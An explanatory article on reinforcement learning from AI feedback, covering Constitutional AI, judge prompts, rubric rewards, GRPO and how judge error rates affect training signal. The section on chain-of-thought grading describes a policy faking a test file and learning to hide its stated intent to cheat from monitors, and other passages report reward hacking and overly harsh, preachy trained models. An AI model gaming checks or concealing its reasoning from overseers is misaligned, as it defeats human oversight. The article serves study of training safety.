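# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how the training signal changes as the AI critic improves

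## How an AI critic's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using rewards decided by a second model rather than a person. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants. In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes answers of the better kind more likely. RLAIF works the same way, except that a model marks the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this change as replacing the probability that a person would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with a model's estimate of that probability. The results then depend on how closely the estimate tracks human judgment and how its errors affect the model that learns from them.

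Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) estimates that one AI preference label costs about 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label, at 2023 prices.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A *critic* is any model that evaluates the policy's answers. Some critics write a *critique*, a text explaining what is wrong with an answer. A *judge* is a critic whose verdict the training process converts into either a *reward*, the number that the policy learns to increase, or a preference label on a pair of answers. The *constitution* is the set of written principles that the critic applies.

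"Critic" has another meaning in much of the reinforcement learning literature. Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is widely used for RLHF, train a value function alongside the policy, and this value function is called the critic. It predicts how much reward a half-written answer will eventually collect, and the algorithm uses the prediction as a baseline. The value function does not apply principles or determine whether the answer deserves its reward. When *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that a newer algorithm "removes critic training and storage", the removed component is the value function, and the judge remains.

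### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of what is harmful. Human oversight of harm consisted of 16 short principles and a few worked examples. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with bad requests.

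The supervised stage came first. Bai and colleagues assembled 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. For each prompt, the helpful model wrote an answer, critiqued it against one principle, then revised it. In one example, the user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model names an app, critiques its answer as an invasion of privacy that may also be illegal, and revises it to advise against the attempt. The team ran this loop four times per prompt and fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, adding ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful. This stage was meant to bring the policy close to acceptable behaviour before reinforcement learning started, so that it would have less to learn by trial and error.

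The researchers found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful than the original responses. For larger models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because the written reasoning gave some view of what the model was doing.

AI feedback in the strict sense entered at the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, as a multiple-choice question. The researchers took the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, normalised them and used them as the label. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons that supplied all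 of the helpfulness signal. They trained a preference model, which scores individual answers, on this mixture, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to raise that score.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models in about 18,400 head-to-head judgments across 24 training snapshots. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human ones, and they almost never gave canned refusals. However, the human labels came from a period when workers tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the new evaluators had instructions to favour answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the change of target rather than from a better labeller. This illustrates an advantage of using a constitution, since developers can change the target by editing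 a few sentences instead of collecting the labels again.

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with written principles and model judgments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document that gives reasons for the behaviour it asks for, and it replaced the earlier list of standalone principles. According to its announcement, Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude models use it to generate synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how those rankings feed into the reward. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text, a phrase that could cover both human and AI preferences.

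### Three routes from verdict to reward

Constitutional AI took the route through a preference model, and the mathematics of that route explains why the judge's confidence matters as well as its choice. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the preference model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and let $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the gap between two answers. The logistic function $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ turns the gap into the preference model's own probability that answer 1 is better. If the judge's label gives that event probability $p$, training minimises the cross-entropy

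$$L = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary RLHF loss, $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.6, and the preference model currently scores it one point higher than answer 2. Then $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.713. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - p = 0.131$, so training narrows the gap. If nothing else constrained the scores, the gap would settle at $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.673. With a label of 0.99, it would instead settle at about 4.6. With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training lasts. An overconfident judge therefore exaggerates differences in reward even when it picks the right answer. This is why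 Bai and colleagues used soft labels and, where the judge wrote out its reasoning first, clamped them to a range around 0.5.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback (RLAIF) with human feedback (RLHF), which the Constitutional AI experiments had not done. They used PaLM 2 Large as the judge and trained the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, mainly to summarise Reddit posts. Against the supervised starting model, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared directly. Both had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the figures to 59% and 61%. The policies also nearly tied on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

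A preference model has a weakness that grows as training proceeds. It learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and the policy moves away from them. Lee and colleagues described such a model as going "stale" and proposed an alternative, direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores every new answer during training and no preference model stands in between. The judge receives a prompt asking for a score from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability $P(i \mid y,x)$ that it assigns to each possible score, normalise, and compute the expected score

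$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x),$$

which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that puts probability 0.5 on a 7, 0.3 on an 8 and 0.2 on a 9 gives an expected score of 7.7, or about 0.49 after a linear rescaling. Using the whole distribution instead of the single likeliest digit lets the reward take values between the whole numbers, so two answers that would both have received a 7 can still differ.

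With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge for both methods, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the supervised baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for the version with a preference model. When the two were compared directly, evaluators chose direct RLAIF 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). On helpful dialogue, the judge and the initial policy were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66% of the time. So a policy can improve using a judge no stronger than itself, at least with models of that generation on these tasks. The drawback of direct RLAIF is that it takes more compute, because it calls the judge for every answer the policy samples, while a preference model needs the large judge only once per label, before reinforcement learning begins.

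The remaining route breaks the verdict into parts. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, computed the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and 0.9 to pitfalls, which they phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"). Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, earns $1.9/2.9 = 0.66$. Other implementations write faults as negatively weighted criteria and credit the answer for each one it avoids, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)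 sets out; the arithmetic comes to the same thing. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall score.

Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and their judge was GPT-4o mini. The implicit version did best. It beat a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which probably flatters a policy trained on rubrics, so the smaller gain may be the better guide to other uses. A follow-up on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts helps to locate the source of the improvement:

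| What the judge received | HealthBench score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

Just showing the judge a good answer recovers 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. A rubric partly serves to transfer knowledge from a stronger source to a cheap judge. But the rubric alone does not determine the training signal. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed the judge, the trained policy changed too.

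### From rewards to a gradient

Whatever the route, an algorithm still has to turn rewards into changes in the policy's weights. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save the memory that PPO spends on its value function. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

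$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy.

Suppose the judge gives four answers rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gets ±1.22.) Adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all answers does not distort the training signal here.

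Next suppose the rewards are 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation has given a difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge, as much weight as a real difference in quality. Some researchers leave out the division for this kind of reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statistical review, points out that leaving it out gives less weight to prompts on which the policy almost always fails but occasionally succeeds, and these may be among the most instructive.

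If all four answers receive 0.9, every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the advantages are all zero. The judge's scores for such a *uniform group* contribute no gradient, no matter how good the answers are or how well the judge assessed them.

### Four senses of a better critic

Since the policy learns only from differences in reward, "a better critic" can mean at least four things.

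The most obvious way an AI judge can improve is in accuracy, meaning that it agrees more often with the true reward, the quality its verdicts are meant to measure. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences on summarisation and found 62.7% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small, 73.8% for Small and 78.0% for Large.

A critic can also become better calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. When Bai and colleagues let larger models reason step by step before choosing, the models became more accurate on 438 test comparisons but less well calibrated. Their direct answers had been reasonably well calibrated, but their written reasoning usually ended by committing to one option, and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. A preference model trained on those raw labels with the loss given above would learn much wider reward gaps than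 the evidence justified.

Separation is whether the critic gives different rewards to the answers that the policy actually produces. If a policy has stopped helping with break-ins altogether, a judge whose only principle forbids such help will be perfectly accurate but give every answer in a group the same reward. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses this case in the prompt that generates its rubric criteria, by listing existing criteria that applied to nearly every run and requesting sharper replacements. Varied scores aren't enough, since random scores also vary. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the scores also have to line up with real success. A small policy wrote and scored its own rubrics, and training the rubric writer against verified outcomes raised average task success from 72.3% to 74.8%. The gain is modest, given that a difference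 of 0.84 points in the same work was within the noise between random seeds.

Finally, a critic can stay accurate while a policy optimises against it. A fixed test set reveals little about this, because the answers that would expose a weakness may not exist until the policy has learned to write them. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models became too harsh towards users, or attached reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on either human or AI feedback began ending summaries with stray full stops and other symbols. They suspected *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises but the quality of the output does not, and removed the symbols before showing the summaries to evaluators.

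Two judge prompts can rank differently on accuracy depending on whether it is measured on the judge's labels or on the preference models trained on them. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt given to the judge. The judge's labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that used step-by-step reasoning. The preference models trained on those labels ranked the other way, with accuracies of 77.9% for the plain prompt and 74.2% for the detailed one. After reinforcement learning, human evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Choosing the preference model with the higher test accuracy would therefore have led to the worse policy. Two policies are too few to support a rule, and Lee and colleagues didn't propose one. They thought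 the way to assess a preference model was to run the reinforcement learning and have people evaluate the resulting policy.

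## Setting up the judge: principles, rubric and form of verdict

### Which model judges

Early work on RLAIF had to establish that a language model could judge answers. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on 438 pairs, in each of which they had already decided which answer was more helpful, honest or harmless. They took 221 pairs from earlier work, but models now got well over 90% of those right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new pairs concerned subtle harms. In some, the better answer engaged harmlessly with the request and the worse one dodged it.

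The judges were pretrained models and helpful assistants of up to 52 billion parameters, which answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. Bai and colleagues compared them with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Larger judges were more accurate. Reasoning step by step before choosing raised accuracy significantly for the larger models, and averaging the probabilities over five samples of reasoning raised it slightly more. Based on the trend, the team expected models above 52 billion parameters to rival the preference models.

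The best model to use as the judge depended on how it had to answer. Bai and colleagues used a pretrained model for plain multiple-choice answers. When they wanted written reasoning before the answer, they used the assistant trained to be helpful, which wrote better reasoning but then gave overconfident probabilities.

Those were 2022 models, and few people now doubt that a large model can judge ordinary answers. Cost is often the bigger constraint, so it matters how much a cheap judge improves with better instructions.

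### What the judge is told

For pairwise comparisons, the judge's instructions are the principles of the constitution, and small changes in their wording can alter the policy. When Bai and colleagues found their trained models too harsh, one remedy was to rewrite some principles so that the judge would avoid over-reactive or accusatory answers. Three of the 16 principles they published include such wording, including one against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The researchers thought behaviour improved, but they relied on their impression of the answers and reported no measurement.

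One clause could plausibly have this effect because, when a principle mentions only harm and two answers both decline a harmful request, the judge has little basis for choosing between them except how strongly each condemns the request. Over thousands of comparisons, the preference model would learn to score condemnation higher. Adding the clause reverses the judge's choice in close cases like these without changing its choice in clear ones.

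A judge working from a rubric needs more detailed rules. The fullest comparison of ways to run such a judge comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. In the notation of the earlier rubric formula, they computed the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge answers "true" on criterion $j$, and the denominator adds up only the positive weights. Unlike the formula of Gunjal and colleagues, which rewards an answer for avoiding a pitfall, this one allows negative weights for faults. Take a rubric with two merits worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −2. An answer with the first merit and no fault earns 5/8, or 0.625. With the fault as well, it earns 3/8, or 0.375.

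A judge can easily misread criteria with negative weights. For these criteria, "true" means that the fault is present, and a judge that uses it to mean "this answer is fine" will subtract 0.25 from every faultless answer in the example. A good part of Zhang and colleagues' prompt explains this, with worked examples. The prompt also tells the judge to return "false" if an answer misses any part of a criterion, except for lists that begin "such as". If the criterion asks for side effects of iron tablets such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, an answer that mentions only cramps still passes.

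The prompt can also set how strict the judge is about evidence. To test how easily a judge's verdicts flip, Zhang and colleagues wrote a conservative rule, which accepts only what is directly observable in the answer, and a permissive one, which also accepts what the answer as a whole reasonably supports. A permissive rule changes only the borderline verdicts, so GRPO does not cancel out its effect as it would an equal increase in every reward in a group.

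### What the judge is shown

In that study the judge received the conversation, the policy's answer and one criterion. A reference answer can help a cheap judge further, as Gunjal and colleagues found. Whether to include the policy's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many current models write before their final answer, is a harder decision. (The judge's own reasoning is a separate matter.)

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives early guidelines for documenting the safety of reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), automated graders, OpenAI's term for judges of this kind, should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. This restriction is meant to keep models from evading the monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

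Suppose a policy writes in its chain of thought that the tests check only one output file, and then fakes that file. A judge that sees the reasoning can mark the answer down. The policy can then recover the reward either by doing the task honestly or by faking the file and leaving out the sentence about the tests. If training reinforces the second response, the cheating continues and the monitor loses its evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that states its intention to cheat as more monitorable than one that omits it. OpenAI evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

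Developers have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the policy's chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the chain of thought could still be monitored. Anyone assessing a training run should therefore check the text the judge received as well as the developer's stated rules.

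A judge that doesn't see the reasoning cannot tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. This probably matters little for rubrics like those of Zhang and colleagues, because their criteria concern the information the answer gives the user.

### How Zhang and colleagues compared forms of verdict

The remaining choices concern the judge's output. Zhang and colleagues started from a common protocol where the judge considers one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They changed one feature at a time and trained a policy with each version.

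They trained two very small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt. The training prompts were 17,011 medical or 16,365 science questions from datasets that Gunjal and colleagues had built. The judge was either the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. They tested on 500 held-out questions from each dataset, plus HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions from 75 fields, for science. Two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each change of protocol.

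A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies against the rubrics, so a higher score means that this model found more of the rubric satisfied. It belongs to the same family as the stronger judge. Averaging the published results over the eight comparisons for each judge, in points out of 100, gives these effects:

| Change from the common protocol | 3B judge: average change | 3B judge: higher score in | 20B judge: average change | 20B judge: higher score in |
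|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | +0.4 | 3 of 8 | +1.1 | 7 of 8 |
| Verdict before critique | +1.8 | 8 of 8 | under +0.1 | 4 of 8 |
| Verdict without critique | +0.8 | 4 of 8 | −0.2 | 4 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | −1.2 | 3 of 8 | −0.4 | 3 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues also calculated two measures from the rewards logged during training, neither of which requires an answer key. The *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs in a group that receive identical rewards, averaged over groups. The *uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward. In their example, six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The six equal rewards form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the group's tie rate is 53.6%. The group is not uniform, so it still gives a gradient.

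The GRPO advantages show how little information that gradient contains. The rewards have a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of 0.263, so each of the six tied answers gets an advantage of +0.47, the next −0.28 and the last −2.56. Training pushes the policy strongly away from the last answer but favors the six top-scoring answers equally, so the policy can't learn whether one of those six was really much better than the others.

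### True/false or a rating

Ratings gave the higher mean score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge. They also lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. But they did not make the judge more accurate overall when Zhang and colleagues checked it against the combined verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings with the 3B judge but lowered it in all four with the 20B judge, where they helped training most.

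Part of the explanation is that ratings distinguish more finely between answers. Two answers may both fail a criterion that asks for all of a drug's side effects, even though one covers far more of them than the other. A true/false judge gives both zero, while a rating judge can give one a 3 and the other a 7. With seven equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow eight possible rewards and ratings allow 71.

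Accuracy also counts errors that GRPO removes. Zhang and colleagues defined accuracy for ratings as one minus the average distance from the reference score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference models would rate three answers 4, 6 and 8, and the judge rates them 2, 4 and 6. The judge's accuracy is only 0.8, but it has the order and the gaps exactly right. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, the advantages are the same as the reference scores would have given. A true/false judge that correctly fails the first answer and passes the other two has perfect accuracy, but its verdicts don't distinguish the 6 from the 8.

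For the same reason, accuracy figures for the two forms of verdict are not strictly comparable. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating that is one point out still scores 0.9. Stability measures have the same problem. Ratings changed less than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings when the researchers repeated the call, and in seven of eight when they altered the evidence rule, but a one-point shift in a rating counts as a change of only 0.1, while a flipped verdict counts as 1.

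Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence that they work better. If the two forms were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would win at least 10 about 23% of the time by chance. But the comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy appears on two test sets. Only five of the 16 gaps are larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, though four of those five favour ratings. Ratings' 7 wins out of 8 with the stronger judge are better evidence, with an average gain of 1.1 points and a largest gain of 3.2.

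Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Ratings did better on three of four test sets, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and worse on the fourth, by 1.0. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so chance may have affected them. A 7B policy is also small by current standards.

### Critique before or after the verdict

In this study, having the judge give its verdict before its critique usually trained a better policy than having it give the critique first. Of the three arrangements (critique first, verdict first, verdict alone), verdict first had the highest mean in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. Those 12 include all eight comparisons with the 3B judge. With the 20B judge, the order made almost no difference on average.

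Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then reach a verdict to match it. That would fit Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that many of their model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. It does not explain why the 3B judge scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, and tied in the other, when it gave a verdict followed by a critique than when it gave a verdict alone. A model writes from left to right, so a critique that follows the verdict cannot have changed it, and the two formats should produce similar verdicts. The prompts differ, however, and perhaps telling the judge that it will have to justify itself has some effect.

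In seven of eight settings, critiques also agreed with their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This is weak evidence of better judging, because a critique written to justify a verdict will tend to agree with it. The judge was more lenient when it gave the verdict first than when it gave the critique first, recognising more of the criteria that an answer met and catching fewer of those it failed.

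These results complicate the account of why ratings help. With the 3B judge, putting the verdict first raised the tie rate in all four settings, for example from 38.0% to 45.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on medicine, and still produced better policies. When the 20B judge gave verdicts without critiques to Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, 38.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 6.2% when it wrote critiques first. Yet the trained policies scored almost the same, with 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the held-out questions. These tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not represent the rest of training. But a lower tie rate does not guarantee a better policy, and apparently a third of groups can be uniform without visible harm to the policy.

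The rating prompt that Zhang and colleagues printed lists the score before the explanation, while the true/false prompt they compared it with lists the explanation first. If the judges filled in the fields in that order, the comparison changed both the form of the verdict and its position. Comparing ratings with true/false verdicts that also came first isolates the effect of form. With the 3B judge, ratings then lose all eight comparisons, but with the 20B judge they still win seven of eight. The case for ratings therefore holds for the stronger judge, but for the weaker one a true/false verdict followed by a reason was the better choice.

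Putting the judge's verdict before its critique improved scores about as much as using a bigger judge, which is useful on a small budget. With the critique first, replacing the 3B judge with the 20B one raised scores by an average of 1.1 points. Keeping the 3B judge and putting the verdict first raised them by 1.8. The 7B rerun is evidence against making this a rule. In that rerun, putting the verdict first raised scores on three of four test sets by a total of 1.4 points, but lowered them by 3.5 points on medical questions.

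### One criterion at a time or all together

With ten criteria and eight answers per prompt, judging each criterion in its own call takes 80 calls, while judging all the criteria together takes eight. Zhang and colleagues found that separate calls gave the higher mean in 10 of 16 comparisons and higher accuracy in seven of eight settings.

Combining the criteria mainly harmed the 3B judge. It became more lenient across the rubric, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle, so the order of the criteria affected the reward. On science questions, its uniformity rate rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. The 20B judge changed far less, with a rise of at most 3.3 percentage points, and the policies trained with it lost 0.4 points on average. In the 7B rerun, each method did better on two test sets. With a capable judge, the saving may be worth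 the small loss.

A single overall score for the whole rubric takes even less compute, and this approach did best for Gunjal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar without training the policy. A judge scored each of several finished answers from 0 to 100, and they kept the answer with the highest score. Choosing among four answers raised the mean by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing among 40 raised it by 17.2. Overall scores can evidently rank a policy's answers well, but that experiment used larger judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the policy could not adapt to them.

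## Calculating how much signal a judge's error rates leave

A judge's prompt and verdict format affect training largely through the mistakes they cause. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers and its mistakes are random, we can calculate how strongly its rewards push the policy towards right answers from how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. These two error rates also give the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a gradient.

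### From error rates to the gradient

Take one prompt and suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's answers to it is right. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Overall the judge accepts a share

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p.$$

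Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's index and write it $J$. A perfect judge has $J = 1$. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has $J = 0$, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative $J$. A judge can have high accuracy even when $J = 0$. For example, when 95% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate.

The share $q$ is also the average reward, which training tries to raise. If TPR and FPR stay fixed while the policy changes, then

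$$\nabla q = J\,\nabla p,$$

so the expected gradient is the true one multiplied by $J$. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the judge pushes the policy in the right direction at 60% of full strength.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the expected update is proportional to $J$. When the group average is subtracted from the rewards of $K$ answers, the expected update is $(1 - 1/K)\,J$ times the true gradient. The factor $(1 - 1/K)$ appears because each answer's reward is included in the average subtracted from it. For groups of eight, it is 7/8 for any judge. The expected update already accounts for uniform groups, so they don't reduce it further. They do use compute for sampling and judging, and they leave fewer groups to estimate the gradient from, which makes the estimate noisier.

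GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, points out that multiplying by $J$ is exact only without this division.

### Mixed groups that contain no real contrast

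If the judge's verdicts on eight answers are independent, the probability that all eight match is

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8.$$

A mixed group gives a gradient, but its verdicts may differ when the answers do not. Splitting the reward variance separates the two cases:

$$q(1-q) = J^2\,p(1-p) + p\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR}).$$

The first term comes from real differences in correctness. The others come from the judge accepting only some of the right answers and only some of the wrong ones. The table compares a perfect judge with the noisy judge above (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2).

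| Judge and share of right answers | Share accepted | Uniform groups of eight | Reward variance | Variance that reflects correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, $p = 0.95$ | 95% | 66% | 0.048 | 100% |
| Noisy, $p = 0.95$ | 77% | 12% | 0.177 | 10% |
| Perfect, $p = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.8% | 0.250 | 100% |
| Noisy, $p = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.8% | 0.250 | 36% |

On the prompt that the policy has nearly mastered, the noisy judge gives a gradient in 88% of groups and the perfect judge in only 34%, but most of the extra gradients are noise. All eight answers are right in 66% of groups, and the noisy judge rejects at least one answer in 83% of these. As a result, 63% of its mixed groups contain no wrong answer. The gradients from these groups have no consistent direction on average, but each one makes the policy less likely to repeat a correct answer.

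The extra groups do not make up for this. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, a group's GRPO update equals its reward standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient directions of its accepted and rejected answers. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the noisy judge's update is half the perfect judge's at $p = 0.95$ and 60% of it at $p = 0.5$. A better judge gives fewer contrasts on easy prompts, but more of them are true, so counting non-uniform groups would favor the wrong judge here. A jump in uniform groups after a switch to a better judge may only mean that false contrasts have disappeared.

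Estimating the two rates requires labelled answers from the policy, and few of its answers to an easy prompt are wrong. At $p = 0.95$, about ten of 200 labelled answers are wrong, so an estimated FPR of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.13.

### How well the formula matches training runs

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of $J$ by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their mathematical model, noise in a judge with positive $J$ delays learning but does not change the final accuracy.

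Real runs have a limited budget and usually a penalty for drifting from the reference copy. As $J$ falls, the gradient from the reward shrinks but the penalty does not, so a noisier judge leaves the policy closer to where it started. Models also differ in how well they tolerate noisy rewards, which $J$ does not capture. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the rewards reversed on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

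The kind of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' experiments at $J = 0.3$, policies scored 16.0 when most errors rejected right programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The variance split may explain the difference. On hard tasks most answers are wrong, so a judge that is erratic about wrong answers produces more noise than one that is equally erratic about right answers.

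Two judges of mathematical answers from the review by Gupta and Joshi show how large this effect can be. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives $J = 0.50$. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which gives $J = 0.59$. On a prompt where 10% of the policy's answers are right, correctness would account for about 10% of the first judge's reward variance and 43% of the second's. Where 90% are right, the figures are 14% and 13%. (The error rates come from different test sets, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't rank the judges.) A strict judge therefore gives more signal on hard prompts, but its advantage fades as the policy improves. Rad and colleagues derive a related result for late training. If the judge never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers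 falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, but if it sometimes does, the share falls only in inverse proportion to time.

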